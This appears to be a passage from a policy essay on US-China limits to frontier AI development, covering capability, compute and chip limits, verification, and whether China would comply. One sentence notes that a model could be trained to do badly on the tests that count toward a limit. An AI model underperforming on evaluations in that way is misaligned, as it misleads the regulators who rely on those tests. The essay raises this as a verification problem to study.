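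Trump has resisted stronger measures. According to The Straits Times, he said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of AI development, and days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

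On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal comes closer to a joint limit than anything the governments have discussed, but the companies would first have to agree on how to measure ability.

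### What a limit would measure

A limit could apply to what AI can do, to the compute used to train it, or to the chips and data centres a developer has.

Capability is most closely tied to the danger, but it is hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring it by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

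Kaplan's last objection is a particular problem for the proposal because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to the perplexity limit could therefore keep training its model this way, and its perplexity might barely change. Broader tests would detect more of the improvement, but earlier comparisons of Chinese and American models show how much the results depend on the choice of tests. A company might also train a model to do badly on the tests that count towards the limit.

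Training compute is easier to define, because a developer can add up the operations in a training run. But as algorithms improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two to keep capability constant. Their estimate is very uncertain, so regulators would not know how fast to lower the limit. A lower limit would also apply to many more developers, including some with small data centres that nobody monitors.

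Chips are the easiest part to count because they are physical objects and only a few companies, such as TSMC, can make them. Inspectors could compare factory records with customs records and what they find in data centres. Large data centres are also hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which requires power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see.

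Some chips would still be smuggled and go uncounted, and as Chinese factories expand, records from Taiwan will cover a smaller share of the world's supply. Counting new chips also misses those already in use, unless owners declare them and let inspectors check.

### How to detect cheating

Even a complete count of chips would not show how they are used, because a data centre can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon on the same hardware. This is a serious problem for a limit like the one in Gan's model, which lets each lab use only 0.06% of its compute for capability research. A lab with a million chips could use 600 of them for this research. If it secretly used 10,000, it would be using almost 17 times its allowance, even though 99% of its chips were being used as permitted.

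A small hidden stock of chips also gives a bigger advantage under a strict limit than in an open race. If a developer with a million chips hides another 50,000, it has 5% more compute than it declared. In a race where compute doubles every six months, that equals less than two weeks of growth. Under Gan's limit, the hidden chips would give it more than 80 times the research compute the agreement allows.

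A limit on research would therefore require inspectors to see how companies use their chips. They could examine records of large computing jobs, interview staff, or use chips that report what kind of work they do. Employees might also report a breach, since a large secret project needs many skilled people. But inspectors with this much access could steal trade secrets or help a foreign intelligence service. Chinese officials already distrust American chips, and American companies would not want Chinese inspectors in their research offices.

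A limit on the number of chips would need much less intrusion. It would also be cruder, because hospitals and online shops would have to compete with AI researchers for the same supply. A developer could respond by moving chips from serving customers to research, as it might under a tariff. The limit would have to be low enough to slow a developer that did this, which would burden everyone else who needs chips.

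In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement can hold if rivals discover a breach before the cheater has gained too large a lead, so inspectors do not have to catch everything. A false alarm would also do less harm under an agreement than under a policy of sabotage, because rivals could respond first with an inspection instead of an attack.

### Whether China would comply

The most common objection to a joint limit is that the United States would obey it and China would not. China has said little to settle this. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing was willing to continue the dialogue with Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's willingness to talk does not mean that it would accept inspectors or slow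 down. Chinese companies that want to build AGI might also resist a limit that their government accepted.

For now, though, the American government is at least as much of an obstacle, because its president opposes global rules. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent argued that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This gives Chinese officials their own reason to doubt that the United States would comply with such rules.

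Under an agreement that doesn't rely on goodwill, each country could slow down only for as long as inspectors confirmed that the other was doing so, and speed up again if they found a breach. The United States would be in a strong position to speed up again because it has about ten times China's compute. The agreement could fail if a breach stayed hidden until it was too late to respond, so the limit has to be one that inspectors can check.

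American companies could also start limiting development without China. In the example at the start of this section, a federal limit on both American developers could delay the dangerous capability until the Chinese developer reached it in month 20, eight months later than it would otherwise appear. That would use up the whole US lead, so a cautious government would impose a shorter pause. A four-month pause by both companies would still delay the capability by four months, compared with two months if only the leader paused.

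### Whether a limit would protect the leading companies

Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits, as Fudenberg and Koh note. This concern has some merit. Gan chose the 0.06% share because it maximizes the companies' own combined value. A company that expects to profit from a limit has a reason to exaggerate the danger. A rule that required every developer to pay for inspectors could also burden a startup while being a trivial cost for Google.

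Still, companies can benefit from a limit that is good for everyone else, since a catastrophe would hurt them too. This argument is stronger if the limit applies only at the frontier, because a startup far below it could keep improving and selling its models while the leaders waited. Investors in open-weight models might object even then, because developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, and a limit would eventually reach those models too.

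The industry's support also makes it more important that someone outside the industry sets the limit. If the leading companies agreed among themselves how much progress to allow, they could weaken competition as well as reduce danger, and their agreement might break competition law. A government can at least give smaller developers and the public a say.

### Whether followers would catch up

A leader that pauses at a fixed level of capability gives up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows or stops, the follower races until it draws level, and then both advance capability at the pace of safety. The leader accepts this only if the danger is high enough and safety is not too far behind. An American government that cares about staying ahead of China would find losing the lead hard to accept.

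A limit on growth, by contrast, would lengthen the US lead. Under the earlier assumptions, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of 8.7 months. If both countries halved the growth rate of their effective compute, the follower would need twice as long, 17.4 months, to reach the leader's present capability.

The United States would therefore prefer a limit on growth, while China would prefer a fixed ceiling that let it catch up. They could compromise by letting China grow somewhat faster, so that the gap closed slowly while safety research continued. Negotiators would then argue over the size of the US lead as well as the danger of AI, which would make agreement harder.
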